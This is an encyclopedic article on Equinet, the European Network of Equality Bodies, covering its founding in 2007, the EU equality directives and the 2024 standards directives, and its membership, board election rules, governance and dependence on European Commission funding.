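# Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies: history, membership, governance, funding and the arrival of AI on its agenda

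## What is Equinet, and how was it founded?

Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, is an association in Brussels whose members are Europe's national equality bodies, the public institutions that assist victims of discrimination, study discrimination and promote equal treatment. It trains their staff, helps them compare cases and methods, and represents them to the European Union and to the Council of Europe, the separate and larger human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The network grew out of a project that six such bodies started in 2002, and it became an international association under Belgian law in 2007. Philea's *European Network of Equality Bodies*, an entry in a philanthropy association's directory, put its membership at 47 in July 2026.

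### What equality bodies do

EU law requires every member state to have at least one equality body. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 (2000/43/EC) introduced this duty for discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. Three later directives extended it to sex discrimination in access to goods and services (2004/113/EC), employment (2006/54/EC) and self-employment (2010/41/EU). A directive sets a result that states must achieve, and each state must then "transpose" it, or write it into national law. Equality bodies have the same basic tasks under all four directives, which the European Commission's *Equality bodies* page lists as giving victims independent assistance, conducting surveys, publishing reports and making recommendations.

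A Belgian case shows the kind of work equality bodies do. In 2005 a director of Feryn, a firm that fitted garage doors, said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, but Belgium's equality body, the Centre for Equal Opportunities and Opposition to Racism, took the firm to court in its own name. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that a public statement of this kind was itself direct discrimination (case C-54/07). *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) cites the case as authority that a court can find discrimination without an identified victim.

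Not every equality body has the power to bring such a case. The early directives set a short list of tasks and left nearly everything else to the member states. Some bodies rule on complaints like a tribunal, so they must be impartial. Others support victims, and some do both. Many are one department of an ombudsman's office or a human rights institute. Denmark has two bodies, a Board of Equal Treatment that decides complaints and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. When the European Commission proposed stricter rules in 2022, it attributed these differences partly to legal traditions and partly to how much each government had wanted to achieve.

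An equality body has few peers in its own country, and often none, but its peers abroad apply the same EU concepts with different tools. Equinet's founders based their case for a network on this in Equinet's *Constitution* (2007), the notarial deed that contains the statutes. They reasoned that bodies that discuss how to interpret equal treatment law come to understand its concepts in a similar way, and can use that understanding whether they decide complaints, argue test cases or press for new legislation. The founders also hoped to raise protection against discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, disability and age to the level of protection against discrimination on grounds of sex, religion or race.

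Equinet does not handle victims' complaints. The European Commission refers people who feel discriminated against to their national equality body, and describes Equinet as a place for exchange and training. None of the purposes in Equinet's statutes concerns individual cases.

### From a project to a legal person

Sarah Cooke O'Dowd, then on Equinet's staff, told the early history in a brief for the network's tenth anniversary, *Equinet: A Network for the Watchdogs of Equality*. Six equality bodies ran the original EU-funded project from 2002 to 2004 with the Migration Policy Group, a think tank on migration and discrimination. The six bodies were Austria's Ombud for Equal Employment Opportunities, Belgium's Centre for Equal Opportunities and Opposition to Racism (which litigated the Feryn case), Ireland's Equality Authority, the Dutch Equal Treatment Commission, the Equality Commission for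 Northern Ireland and Sweden's Ombudsman against Ethnic Discrimination. Only the Northern Irish body has kept its name. The Belgian one is now Unia, and national human rights institutions have replaced the Irish and Dutch ones.

The project focused on cooperation between specialised bodies in putting equal treatment law into effect. When it continued in 2004, it took on the more ambitious aims of promoting uniform application of EU law across countries and levelling up legal protection for victims.

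On 12 April 2007, Chila van der Bas of Utrecht and Dirk De Meirleir of Ghent established Equinet as an *association internationale sans but lucratif* (AISBL) before a notary in Saint-Josse-ten-Noode, Brussels. An AISBL is the Belgian legal form for an international not-for-profit association, which the deed's English translation renders as "INFPA". No equality body signed the deed, and the notary recorded both founders as private individuals, although van der Bas, of the Dutch Equal Treatment Commission, was already chairing the network.

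Under the Belgian law of the time, the deed alone did not give an AISBL legal personality, which it acquired only on the date of a royal decree recognising it. Equinet's own histories give only the year 2007 for its establishment, so 12 April is best taken as the date of the founding act, not the date Equinet became a legal entity.

The network existed before it became a legal association in 2007. Equinet's anniversary brief lists van der Bas as chair from 2005 to 2009, a term that began two years before the association was founded. Equinet also counted its 2017 general meeting as its twelfth, which puts the first in 2006 if it met once a year. The tenth anniversary that Equinet marked with a conference in October 2017 was therefore that of the association's founding, not the network's.

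Equinet probably incorporated in 2007 largely because an association with legal personality can sign a grant agreement and employ people. The European Commission gave the new association a grant that same year. The Secretariat, Equinet's paid staff in Brussels, probably started work in 2008, though Equinet's own publications leave some doubt. Equinet's staff biography of Anne Gaspard, who became Executive Director in 2008, dates the "first establishment" of the Secretariat to that year. A leaflet that Equinet issued in about 2015 mentions the Secretariat's good relations with the EU institutions "since the network was established in 2007", but that date refers to the founding of the network.

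### Purposes on paper, and how the mission moved

Article 3 of the 2007 statutes defines Equinet as a grouping of organisations with a similar mandate and profile, and gives it eight purposes. Equinet is to develop the equality concepts used in European and national laws, develop equality bodies' strategies for enforcing them, raise the bodies' problems at European level, and cooperate with other organisations in the field. It is also to build up the bodies' skills, maintain a source of information for them, give their staff chances to meet, and help them support good practice in institutions that promote equal opportunities. The founders added that members regard their part in the network as one of their national tasks.

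The English column of the deed contains mistranslations, so it is worth checking against the French. For example, it describes equality bodies as funding "independent councils" instead of giving advice independently, and it translates test cases before the courts as "type cases before juries".

Equinet's statutes limit what it can do, and its four-year strategic plans set out its priorities within those limits. The first plan, for 2007 to 2010, aimed to help equality bodies benefit from each other's experience and make their views heard in Europe. The second, for 2011 to 2014, focused more on the members' work at home, where Equinet was to help them "achieve and exercise their full potential". Membership grew, and in 2013 Equinet absorbed the separate network of gender equality bodies that the European Commission had coordinated. Before then, bodies dealing with sex discrimination and bodies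 dealing with race had met separately, even where one institution did both jobs.

By the time of the third plan, for 2015 to 2018, many members were struggling. Governments had cut budgets after the financial crisis, widened some bodies' remits without extra funding, and merged others into institutions with different priorities. Cooke O'Dowd also records political interference. Equinet responded by writing to national decision-makers and, in some cases, telling the European Commission that a state might be in breach of the directives. The members adopted the plan at their 2014 general meeting. It still described Equinet as a professional platform for cooperation, capacity building and peer support, but the mission was now to help equality bodies be "independent and effective as valuable catalysts for more equal societies" (Equinet, 2014).

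The two plans since then have kept that mission and set more ambitious goals. For 2019 to 2022, Equinet (2019) undertook to act as the bodies' "expert voice" and named substantive equality as the goal, meaning equality in people's actual circumstances as well as in the wording of the law. In the plan for 2023 to 2026, Equinet also aims to address structural and institutional barriers. The plan's three broad objectives are to strengthen equality bodies, to speak for them as experts, and to keep the network running well. This is the latest plan listed on Equinet's *Work and Strategic Plans* page.

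These are Equinet's descriptions of itself, so a change of adjective may not mean much. Its statutes included both mutual help among members and a European voice for them from the start. But the later emphasis on independence also showed in practice, in the campaign that took up much of the following decade.

### The campaign for binding standards

In 2015, equality bodies in the network began discussing what guarantees they needed. In 2016, Equinet published a working paper, *Developing Standards for Equality Bodies*, by Niall Crowley, a former head of Ireland's Equality Authority. Equinet used it to ask for EU standards on the bodies' independence, effectiveness, functions and powers. The existing directives required equality bodies to exist but did not protect them from governments that severely underfunded them or pressured their directors.

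Others were asking for similar things. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), a Council of Europe body, had urged states to set up equality bodies as early as 1997, and in December 2017 it revised its recommendation to cover their independence and powers in detail. In June 2018 the European Commission issued its own non-binding recommendation. Equinet's account of the campaign, *Standards for Equality Bodies*, notes that by 2021 the Commission's own review had found most of the problems unresolved. The European Parliament asked for legislation that year, and the Commission could also cite support from the Council in 2022. On 7 December 2022 the Commission announced measures that Agence Europe's *European Commission wants strong equality bodies in all Member States* reported as the first binding ones of their kind.

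There were two proposals because the EU treaties provide two legal bases. Parliament and the Council legislate together on sex discrimination at work, but on race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation the Council has to be unanimous and Parliament can only consent or refuse, so every government had a veto. Equinet published a position paper suggesting improvements, and its staff and members appeared before Parliament's women's rights committee in May 2023. Parliament approved the final texts on 10 April 2024 and the Council on 7 May. They became Directives (EU) 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, the second of which is dated 14 May, when it was signed.

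It is hard to establish how much of this was Equinet's doing. In Social Europe's *Standards for equality bodies nearly done*, Crowley credited it with "a central role", but Crowley had written the 2016 paper. The Council of the EU named the 2018 recommendation, ECRI's text and the United Nations principles for human rights institutions as models for the directive, and did not mention Equinet. That omission proves little, since legislators cite official instruments, not lobbying papers. It seems fair to credit Equinet with keeping up the demand and supplying evidence from its members, but it is unclear whether the law would have come without it.

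The directives cover the subjects on which Equinet had asked for standards. Equality bodies must be free from external influence and have enough staff, money and technical means, including those needed to assess automated systems for discrimination. Their services must be free for victims and accessible to people with disabilities. States must consult them on relevant laws. Their mandate must now also cover discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment, and on sex in social security, areas where earlier EU law did not require an equality body.

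However, governments kept considerable discretion on several of these points. An equality body may still sit inside a ministry if there are safeguards for its independence. The requirement for "sufficient" resources doesn't specify an amount. A state may assign inquiries to another authority, and may choose whether its equality body issues binding decisions or only opinions. It has to allow the body only one of three forms of court action: on behalf of victims, in support of them, or in the body's own name. The power that the Belgian centre used against Feryn is therefore still optional. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), the negotiators gave states more flexibility than the Commission had proposed.

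The Council of the EU wrote that the new standards do not extend the scope of the older anti-discrimination directives. Equinet's own summary can mislead on this point, because it expects the new directives to bring "wider mandates to cover all manifestations of discrimination". If a landlord turns away a disabled person, that person has no new claim under EU law to an equality body's help, although national law may well provide one. Equinet is more exact in its guidance to members and campaigners, where its *Legal Digest Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024) treats the texts as a minimum and argues that states "can and should go further".

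States had until 19 June 2026 to transpose both directives. The European Commission announced in *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* that 22 of the 27 would receive letters of formal notice because they had not notified complete transposition. The Commission's Representation in Spain (2026) published its version of the announcement on 15 July. Only Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden were not due to receive a letter. The 22 included four of the five EU countries whose equality bodies started the 2002 project, as well as Cyprus, which in February had hosted a high-level conference on transposing the directives.

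A state on the list may have passed part of the necessary law, and a state not on it has notified its measures, though these may not be adequate. States are often late in adopting directives. In the same round, all 27 received letters over a directive on the energy performance of buildings, and 14 received them over one against abusive lawsuits, as EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) also reported. Twenty-two is towards the upper end, but it is not by itself a sign of particular hostility to equality bodies.

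The letters gave governments two months to reply. If a state still does not comply, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion and then refer the case to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties, according to *The EU takes legal action against Member States*, a guide from the disability rights network ENIL. It will take longer to find out whether the bodies are in fact more independent and better funded. The Commission adopted common indicators for measuring this only in June 2026, after work that involved Equinet, and the first national reports are not due until June 2031.

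## Who belongs to Equinet, and how do members control it?

Equinet's members are institutions, and each has one vote in the general meeting, whatever the size of its country. The network had 28 members in 24 countries in 2007 and 38 in 31 countries in 2012. Machacova's *Draft Minutes of the 12th Annual General Meeting of Equinet* recorded 46 members from 34 countries in October 2017. The total has barely changed since. Some counts for 2024 give 48, but Equinet's *Highlights 2024* (2025) lists 47 members in 38 countries. Equinet's *Calendar 2025* (2025) and Philea's directory entry of July 2026, the latest count, also give 47.

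Between 2017 and 2024, Equinet therefore gained four countries but only one member. Its membership in the countries it already covered must have fallen by three, or by two if the 38 countries include Great Britain and Northern Ireland separately, as the country list in Equinet's election rules does.

Many countries have more than one member because EU law lets a state divide the work among several bodies. Austria and Croatia each sent a general equality body and a disability ombudsman to the 2017 meeting, and Finland sent its gender equality and non-discrimination ombudsmen. The United Kingdom has two members because Northern Ireland has its own equality law and commission. Because Finland has two members, it casts two votes, while Germany, with a single federal agency, casts one.

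Mergers are one likely reason for the losses. In Hungary, for example, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights took over the Equal Treatment Authority in 2021. But under Equinet's 2007 statutes, when another institution absorbs a member, the membership continues until the absorbing institution resigns it, so a merger alone does not reduce the number of members. A reduction is more likely when the absorbing institution was already a member and sees no reason to pay for two memberships.

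### Joining and leaving

Most of the rules on membership come from Equinet's 2007 statutes. Equinet amended one article in 2017, and the extracts attached to its guide to the 2023 Board election still had the 2007 wording. Belgium has replaced the law under which Equinet was founded, and existing associations had until 1 January 2024 to adapt their statutes to the new code, so a newer version may exist.

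A body that wants to join applies in writing to the executive director and accepts the statutes. The Board decides by simple majority, and the general meeting must then ratify the decision. Equinet need not give reasons for a rejection. Applicants should have the mission and profile described in Article 3, but Equinet can admit an organisation that doesn't meet some of the criteria if this is "in the interest of the association". That clause gives the Board wide discretion, and the ratifying vote is the only check on it.

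Equinet describes equality bodies as independent, but it does not make independence from government a separate condition of entry. Italy's member, UNAR, is an office within the prime minister's department, and it has the same vote as an ombudsman who answers to parliament.

Equinet also has observers, a category that was not in the 2007 membership rules. Under the 2023 election rules, observers cannot vote or nominate candidates for the Board. A newly admitted member can vote in a Board election at the meeting that ratifies its admission, but it cannot nominate a candidate until the next election.

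A member can resign at any time by writing to the president, but it keeps its vote and its financial obligations until the end of the following financial year. Equinet's financial year is the calendar year, so a body that resigned in March 2026 would remain a member until the end of 2027. To exclude a member, the Board has to hear the member's defence and then put the proposal to the general meeting. In the meantime, the Board can suspend the member's rights, presumably including the right to vote on its own exclusion.

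### The 2017 amendment

Under the original Article 3, Equinet's members came from the EU, countries about to join it, Norway and the "ERA", as the English translation has it. The founders meant the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The French column of the deed has "EER", the area's Dutch initials, which probably explains the mistake. Since Norway is in the EEA, the article didn't need to name it separately.

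By 2017 there was a more practical reason to revise the article, because equality bodies from the Eastern Partnership, the EU's programme for six of its eastern neighbours, had been asking whether they could join. Evelyn Collins, who chaired the Board, and Tamás Kádár, then head of the Secretariat's policy and legal team, presented a new wording to the general meeting. It covers the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), candidate and potential candidate countries, and other European countries that have brought their laws close to EU equality law. The reference to EFTA allows for members from Switzerland, which is outside the EEA. Equinet could already have admitted bodies from all these places under the clause on the association's interest, so the amendment mainly clarified the rules.

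The change required at least two thirds of the members to be present or vote by proxy, and four fifths of those taking part to agree. With 46 members, at least 31 had to take part. Machacova recorded 40, of which 35 had a voting representative in the room and five had given proxies. Four fifths of 40 is 32, so nine members could have blocked the change, but all 40 voted in favour. The change may also have needed royal approval, because Article 3 also contains the association's purposes, and Belgian law required that approval for changes to those.

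The country list in the 2023 election guide includes Georgia and Moldova, both in the Eastern Partnership, and Kosovo, which the EU treats as a potential candidate. Georgia's Public Defender had already sent two people to the 2017 meeting. Moldova became an EU candidate in 2022 and Georgia in 2023, so today both would qualify without the clause on similar laws.

The clause may now matter more to the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020 and belongs to none of the groups the article names. Its two equality bodies are still members, and the British one sent its "Brexit manager" to the 2017 meeting. The 2023 list covers all 27 EU states and ten other countries, but not Iceland, Switzerland, Turkey or Ukraine.

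### What the general meeting decides

Equinet's 2007 statutes give the general meeting of members full powers to pursue the association's aims. Only the general meeting can change the statutes, elect or dismiss directors, approve the budget and accounts, exclude a member or dissolve Equinet. According to Equinet's outline of its governance, the members also adopt the strategic plan and the yearly work plan.

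The meeting takes place every year, and a third of the members can demand an extra one. The executive director must send the agenda at least 21 days ahead, or eight if every member consents, and members can decide only on items listed in it. A member that cannot attend may give its vote to another member, which can hold at most two proxies. With 47 members, the thresholds are as follows.

| Decision | Members that must take part | Votes needed at that turnout |
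|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision, such as the work plan | 24 | 13 |
| Excluding a member or dismissing a director | 32 | 22 |
| Changing the statutes or dissolving Equinet | 32 | 26 |

If too few members attend a meeting to change the statutes, the Board can call a second one, which decides by the same four-fifths majority whatever the turnout. Only the Board or two thirds of the members can propose such a change, so it is hard for members to start one without the Board.

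Turnout in 2017 was well above the minimum. The members voted unanimously on the amendment, the next year's work plan and budget, the previous year's accounts and the minutes, all in a 15-minute slot. They may have settled any differences beforehand, since Equinet had sent them the documents in advance. Or many members may have little time to examine a plan that the Board and Secretariat have already prepared.

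Besides voting each year, members influence Equinet through its expert groups. Staff of the equality bodies sit in these groups, choose the moderators from among themselves and produce much of what the network publishes. A member that cares about one subject can probably achieve more there than by voting on a work plan.

### The Board between meetings

In its 2023 election guide, Equinet called the Board "the highest governing body of the Network" and put it in charge of the general strategic direction. This seems to contradict the statutes and Equinet's own outline of its governance, in which only members may decide on strategy.

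In practice, the Board supervises Equinet's work and drafts proposals for the members to adopt. The directors prepare the strategic plan, for example, which then goes to the general meeting. Between meetings, the Board has every management power that the law or the statutes do not reserve for the members. It appoints and can dismiss the executive director, hires staff and sets their terms. The members elect the directors and can remove them, although "highest governing body" is a reasonable description of the Board's day-to-day role.

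In the French text of the statutes, the Board's powers are subject to those of the general meeting. The English translation obscures this with the phrase "orders of reference", which Equinet copied into the 2023 guide.

### How a Board election works

Members adopted the election procedure in 2010 and amended it in 2022. Every two years, each member may nominate one of its senior staff, who must have adequate English and attend the meeting unless prevented by force majeure. The election guide divides the countries into three geographical clusters with three seats each. One cluster runs from Norway to Portugal, another covers Germany, Austria, Finland and most of central and eastern Europe, and the third covers Italy and the south-east.

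Each member votes by secret ballot for nine candidates, three from each cluster. Each cluster has reserved seats, but all members vote on who fills them. The Swedish ombudsman, for example, helps choose the directors from the Balkans, and a candidate from Serbia needs support from well beyond the region.

In each cluster, the three candidates with the most votes win, provided that each has at least five votes. If fewer than three reach five, any empty seat goes to the best-placed unelected candidate from another cluster. If candidates tie for the last seat, the members vote again, and if the tie persists, the seat is decided by drawing lots. A tied candidate loses the seat if someone from the same country is already on the Board, but outside such ties two directors may come from one country. If only six candidates reach the minimum, the Board can start work with six directors. If fewer than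 six do, the members vote again.

The 2023 rules might have changed the result of the 2017 election, in which eleven candidates stood for nine seats and the winners received between 25 and 38 of the 40 votes. Under the later clusters, four of the winners were from central and eastern Europe and only two from the south-east. The 2023 rules would have given the ninth seat to a third south-eastern candidate with at least five votes. Sylwia Spurek of Poland's human rights commissioner's office, who had the fewest votes of the four central and eastern European winners, would then have lost.

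The 2024 Board had three directors from each cluster: Belgium, Portugal and Sweden; Austria, Estonia and Finland; and Greece, Malta and Slovenia. All nine countries are in the EU, as was every country with a director in the 2015 to 2017 and 2017 to 2019 terms, including the United Kingdom at the time. Candidates from outside the EU may stand, and Bosnia and Herzegovina's ombudsperson ran unsuccessfully in 2017. Three Boards are a small sample, but the clusters have spread seats across regions without bringing in non-EU members.

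### Directors in their own name

Directors must be senior staff of a member, but they sit on the Board as individuals, and their institutions should not require them to seek instructions before voting. This makes it easier for the Board to act for the whole network and gives directors some protection when a government is putting pressure on their institution. If a director leaves, the institution cannot simply send a successor.

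The protection has a gap, because a director who no longer holds a senior post at a member institution automatically loses the Board seat. A government can therefore remove a director from Equinet's Board by forcing them out as head of their equality body. This is plausible because some directors come from institutions under pressure. On the day of the 2017 election, Spurek told the members that the Polish commissioner had faced attacks from the government and public media, and budget cuts that took resources back to 2011 levels.

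The remaining directors can appoint a temporary substitute for the rest of the term, and they seem to have done so after Spurek left. The draft minutes of the October 2019 meeting (Equinet, 2020) no longer list Spurek, who had become a member of the European Parliament that year, as a director, but they do list Rhoda Garland of Malta's disability rights commission. Garland had been one of the two unsuccessful candidates in 2017. Choosing a runner-up respected the members' vote to some extent, but the rules do not require it.

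A person may serve on the Board for up to three consecutive terms, or six years, and the rules do not bar a later return. The limit probably dates from the 2022 amendment, or at least was not applied before it. Tena Šimonović Einwalter, now Croatia's Ombudswoman, served four consecutive terms, first as a director from 2015 to 2017 and then as chair for three terms. Directors come from a fairly small group, and four of the nine in 2024 had already sat on the Board by 2019. Their experience is useful to an unpaid Board that meets four times a year, though it leaves fewer places for newcomers when they return.

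### Chairs since 2005

The directors elect the chair from among themselves at their first meeting, so members choose the chair only indirectly. Chila van der Bas, one of the two founders, held the post until 2009. Mandana Zarrehparvar of the Danish Institute for Human Rights appears to have come next, followed by Jozef De Witte of Belgium's Centre for Equal Opportunities. Šimonović Einwalter took over from Collins, chief executive of the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland, in 2017.

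Patrick Charlier, director of the Belgian body Unia, became chair in October 2023, as the Ombudswoman of the Republic of Croatia reported. He had been treasurer under both Collins and Šimonović Einwalter. His two-year term as chair ended with the general meeting of 7 October 2025, where members were due to elect a new Board, according to Equinet's *Equality Today* (2025).

It is unclear whether Charlier remained chair after that meeting. The European Network of Ombudsmen's *Deputy Ombudswoman new member of Equinet Executive Board* (2026) reports the election of Dijana Kesonja, Croatia's Deputy Ombudswoman, as a director for 2025 to 2027. The notice is dated May 2026, seven months after the general meeting, so Kesonja may have filled a vacancy.

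### The Secretariat

The Secretariat carries out the work plan and represents Equinet in its daily dealings with funders and other organisations. Equinet places it under the Board's "direct supervision", and its staff report on progress at Board meetings. Six staff members and two trainees attended the 2017 general meeting. In 2024 the team list had 14 staff, some on short project contracts, and five trainees.

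Anne Gaspard led the Secretariat alone as Executive Director from 2008 until February 2022, when she and Kádár became co-directors. Gaspard took charge of strategic engagement, and Kádár of operations, policy and legal work. The statutes mention only one executive director, but they let the Board delegate daily management to "one or more employees", so the change may not have required an amendment. Both co-directors signed Equinet's review of 2024, published in June 2025.

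By then Gaspard had helped to run Equinet for 17 years, nearly three times as long as a director can now serve without a break. The Board can dismiss its senior staff, but it also relies on them for much of what it knows about the network. Members have also gained a way to make themselves heard that the statutes do not mention. In 2024 Equinet brought the heads of its member bodies together for the first time in a "Leadership Hub", where they could talk in confidence. Heads of equality bodies met again in Vienna in April 2026, while Equinet was preparing its next strategy. In *Commissioner at EQUINET Meeting*, Serbia's Commissioner for the Protection of Equality, Milan Antonijević, described a discussion about where to direct resources and how to remain relevant.

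## Who pays for Equinet, and what follows from that?

The European Union pays for nearly everything Equinet does. In its 2020 budget, EU money made up 94.93% of income and members' fees the other 5.07%. The grant comes from the European Commission, one of the institutions Equinet advises and lobbies.

### From PROGRESS to CERV

The Commission first funded the new association in 2007 through PROGRESS, the EU's employment and social affairs programme at the time, which supported Equinet until 2013. The Rights, Equality and Citizenship programme was due to take over in January 2014, but Parliament and the Council did not pass its regulation until 17 December 2013, and the programme was not ready in time. The Commission filled the gap by giving Equinet a one-year action grant from leftover PROGRESS money instead of an operating grant.

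According to the European Commission's *Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values multiannual work programme for 2026-2027* (2025), an operating grant supports the running of a body whose aims form part of an EU policy, while an action grant pays for a particular activity that serves one. For Equinet's members, the switch mainly meant more paperwork. Equinet (2014) warned them of stricter reporting rules and asked for timesheets, salary sheets, proof of salary payments, and secondment letters. It needed these because it counted the time that members' staff spent on network activities, such as working groups, towards its own share of the costs. That time was valued at €125,372 in a budget of €925,154.

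The operating grant returned in 2015 on easier terms. Equinet now had to find at least 5% of its costs outside the grant, down from roughly 25%, and expected to cover that share from fees alone.

In 2021 the EU merged this programme with another to create the Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values programme (CERV), which runs until the end of 2027. CERV was also late. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 28 April, backdated it to 1 January and let organisations claim costs from that date.

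### The terms of the present grant

Most organisations compete for CERV money by answering a call for proposals. Equinet does not have to. For 2026 and 2027 the Commission invites it to submit a proposal with its priorities for the year, which must fit four that the Commission has set:

- cooperation and exchange of information between equality bodies;
- stronger capacity in those bodies to promote equal treatment and deal with discrimination;
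- putting the 2024 standards directives into national law and practice;
- public awareness of equal treatment and of what equality bodies do.

Unlike the standards directives, AI is not named in any of the four. The second is broad enough to include it, so Equinet can presumably still use the grant for AI work.

The Commission may also let Equinet pass some of the money on to its members for their own activities, a practice officials call re-granting. This could help poorly funded equality bodies, but it would also put Equinet in an awkward position, because the directors who supervise its spending are senior staff of the institutions that could receive the money.

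The work programme gives the grant's legal basis as Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/692* (2021), which set up CERV. That article only lists the aims of CERV's equality strand. Article 14(3) allows the Commission to give Equinet an operating grant without a competitive call, to cover the costs of its permanent work programme. The regulation's preamble justifies this by describing Equinet as "the only entity which ensures coordination of activities between equality bodies"; Equinet itself used the phrase "de facto monopoly" in 2014. In its work programme for 2025, the European Commission (2024) also relied on Article 195(d) of the EU's general financial rules, which covers bodies that a law names as grant recipients.

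Article 14(3) protects Equinet from rivals, but it doesn't guarantee any money. The Commission "may" award the grant, and neither the regulation nor the work programme sets an amount. The work programme gives only the total for all grants under the equality strand, which is €28.5 million in 2026 and €27.7 million in 2027. That total also covers projects on antisemitism, anti-Muslim hatred and children's rights, among others. The EU contribution in Equinet's 2020 budget equals about 4% of the 2026 total. The present grant is probably larger, because Equinet reported that the Commission had increased its budget starting in 2025 to pay for more work on the standards directives, gender equality and AI, and for more capacity in finance and membership.

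### What the accounts show

Equinet's 2013 accounts, its 2015 budget (drawn up when the easier terms began) and its 2020 accounts show how its funding works. All amounts are in euros.

| Year | EU grant | Members' fees | Members' staff time | Total | EU share of cash income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, accounts | 715,006 | 62,028 | 156,466 | 933,499 | 92.0% |
| 2015, budget | 949,998 | 67,000 | none | 1,016,998 | 93.4% |
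| 2020, budget | 1,197,397 | 64,000 | none | 1,261,397 | 94.9% |
| 2020, audited | 795,931 | 42,509 | none | 838,440 | 94.9% |

The EU's share of Equinet's total income rose from 77% in 2013 to 95% in 2020, mostly because of a change in accounting. The 2013 accounts counted as income the value of staff time that members had already paid for, which Equinet could not spend. The EU already provided 92% of Equinet's cash income in 2013.

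The 2013 accounts also show how closely the Commission checked Equinet's spending. The Commission audited them, its third audit in two years, and rejected €14,383 of the €778,842 that Equinet had spent. Equinet contested €9,175 of this, enough to make the difference between a loss and a surplus for the year. With the full amount rejected, it had a loss of €1,808. Had it won the dispute, it would have had a surplus of €7,367.

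In 2020, by contrast, Equinet underspent. The pandemic almost stopped travel, so Equinet spent only €3,326 of the €305,050 it had budgeted for it. Other costs fell as well, and total spending came to €838,440, a third less than budgeted. The EU pays a fixed share of actual costs, 94.93%, so its contribution fell to €795,931. The Commission had paid €1,000,000 in advance, so the network owed €204,069 back, according to the accounts that Equinet (2021) put to its members.

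Under this system, Equinet cannot save much in a quiet year for a difficult one, because the EU takes back about 95 cents of every euro it saves. A funder has good reason to reclaim unspent money, but this means Equinet can build a reserve only from membership fees. Members paid €70,000 for 2020, and Equinet needed €42,509 of that to cover its share of the costs. It put the remaining €27,491 aside and entered 2021 with reserves of €53,193, slightly less than one month's staff costs.

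Audited accounts more recent than these are not easy to find, which is a weakness in a body that depends on public money. These accounts predate the 2025 increase and most of the CERV period.

### Members' fees and other income

The accounts list only the total fees, so it is unclear whether large institutions pay more than small ones. With about 47 members, the €70,000 total averages roughly €1,500 each. Members have some control over the total because they vote on the budget, which includes fee income.

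Fees have not kept pace with the network's growth. Between the 2013 accounts and the 2020 budget, the EU grant rose by two thirds and fee income by 3%. Members would have had to pay almost twenty times as much to fund the whole 2020 budget themselves. Some equality bodies could perhaps afford a fee of €27,000 a year, but those whose governments have cut their budgets would probably leave.

In 2024 the equality bodies of Germany, Italy, Norway and Sweden and the Belgian body Unia gave Equinet money beyond their membership fees. Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency paid for a project to help other members prepare for the standards directives, and two of Equinet's staff worked on it from July. Italy's UNAR was Equinet's partner for a conference in Rome on discrimination and sport. Equinet has also had separately funded projects on AI. This money somewhat reduces Equinet's reliance on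 the Commission, but it is usually tied to a particular subject, and UNAR's contribution comes from within the Italian government.

### Can Equinet criticise its funder?

Equinet has reason to be careful with the Commission because it needs a new grant every year, has almost no reserves and could not replace the grant with membership fees. Staff whose salaries depend on the next grant may soften a position paper without any threat or request from the Commission, and readers would not be able to tell from what Equinet publishes.

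Equinet's members, not the Commission, elect the Board and adopt the plans, and the grant conditions leave them considerable room. The Commission's four priorities are so general that most of what Equinet did in 2024 would fit them. That year, for example, it trained lawyers from equality bodies to submit expert opinions to courts. It also held a seminar in Vilnius on situation testing, in which researchers send out matched applicants to see whether a landlord or employer treats them differently.

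The members have much less say over the amount of funding. They can reject a work plan that follows the Commission's wishes too closely, but they have no other source of money for a different one. The 2025 increase is a partial test of whether Equinet or the Commission sets the priorities. It was for three subjects, and Equinet was already active on all of them. For example, it had made its AI group permanent in 2024. The funding here seems to have followed the network's choices, although Equinet may also have chosen subjects it expected the Commission to support.

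None of the published conditions forbids criticism of the EU. Recipients have to acknowledge the funding and respect the EU's founding values. The preamble to the CERV regulation lists advocacy and "other watchdog activities" among the work that EU money should support, though it mentions these in connection with civil society organisations. But an annex to the same regulation includes "developing the capacity of European networks to promote and further develop Union law" among the activities to be funded, which might create a conflict for a network that thinks a piece of EU law is a mistake.

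How much Equinet's dependence on EU money matters therefore varies with whom it is trying to influence. It probably matters little when the target is a national government. The third priority covers helping members to "advocate for structural and legal reforms at national level", so the Commission is openly paying for pressure on the member states. EU money may even make the network more independent of national governments. They fund the equality bodies, so if Equinet relied on membership fees, a government that cut its equality body's budget would also weaken the network.

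Criticising the Commission itself is harder for Equinet, but during the campaign for binding standards it publicly asked for more than the Commission was offering. The grants continued throughout the campaign and increased soon after the directives passed.

That record is weak evidence against the idea that the Commission punishes disagreement, because Equinet was asking for more EU equality law, which would also give the Commission more to enforce. A better test would be a dispute in which Equinet opposed something the Commission badly wanted, or defended a law the Commission wanted to drop.

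### After 2027

CERV ends with the EU's current seven-year budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to merge it with Creative Europe, the fund for culture and media, into a programme called AgoraEU for 2028 to 2034. Equality would come under a strand called CERV+. In the End FGM European Network's *Joint statement as EU Commission boosts funding to strengthen rights, equality*, civil society groups welcomed a plan to more than double its funding.

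Equinet would keep its special position under the proposed regulation. The preamble to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls for supporting Equinet for the same reason as before, that no other body coordinates equality bodies. The governments' working text of 24 March 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again allows an operating grant without a call for proposals, and adds cooperation and capacity-building to the reasons for supporting the network. This text was a draft for negotiation, and the final law may differ.

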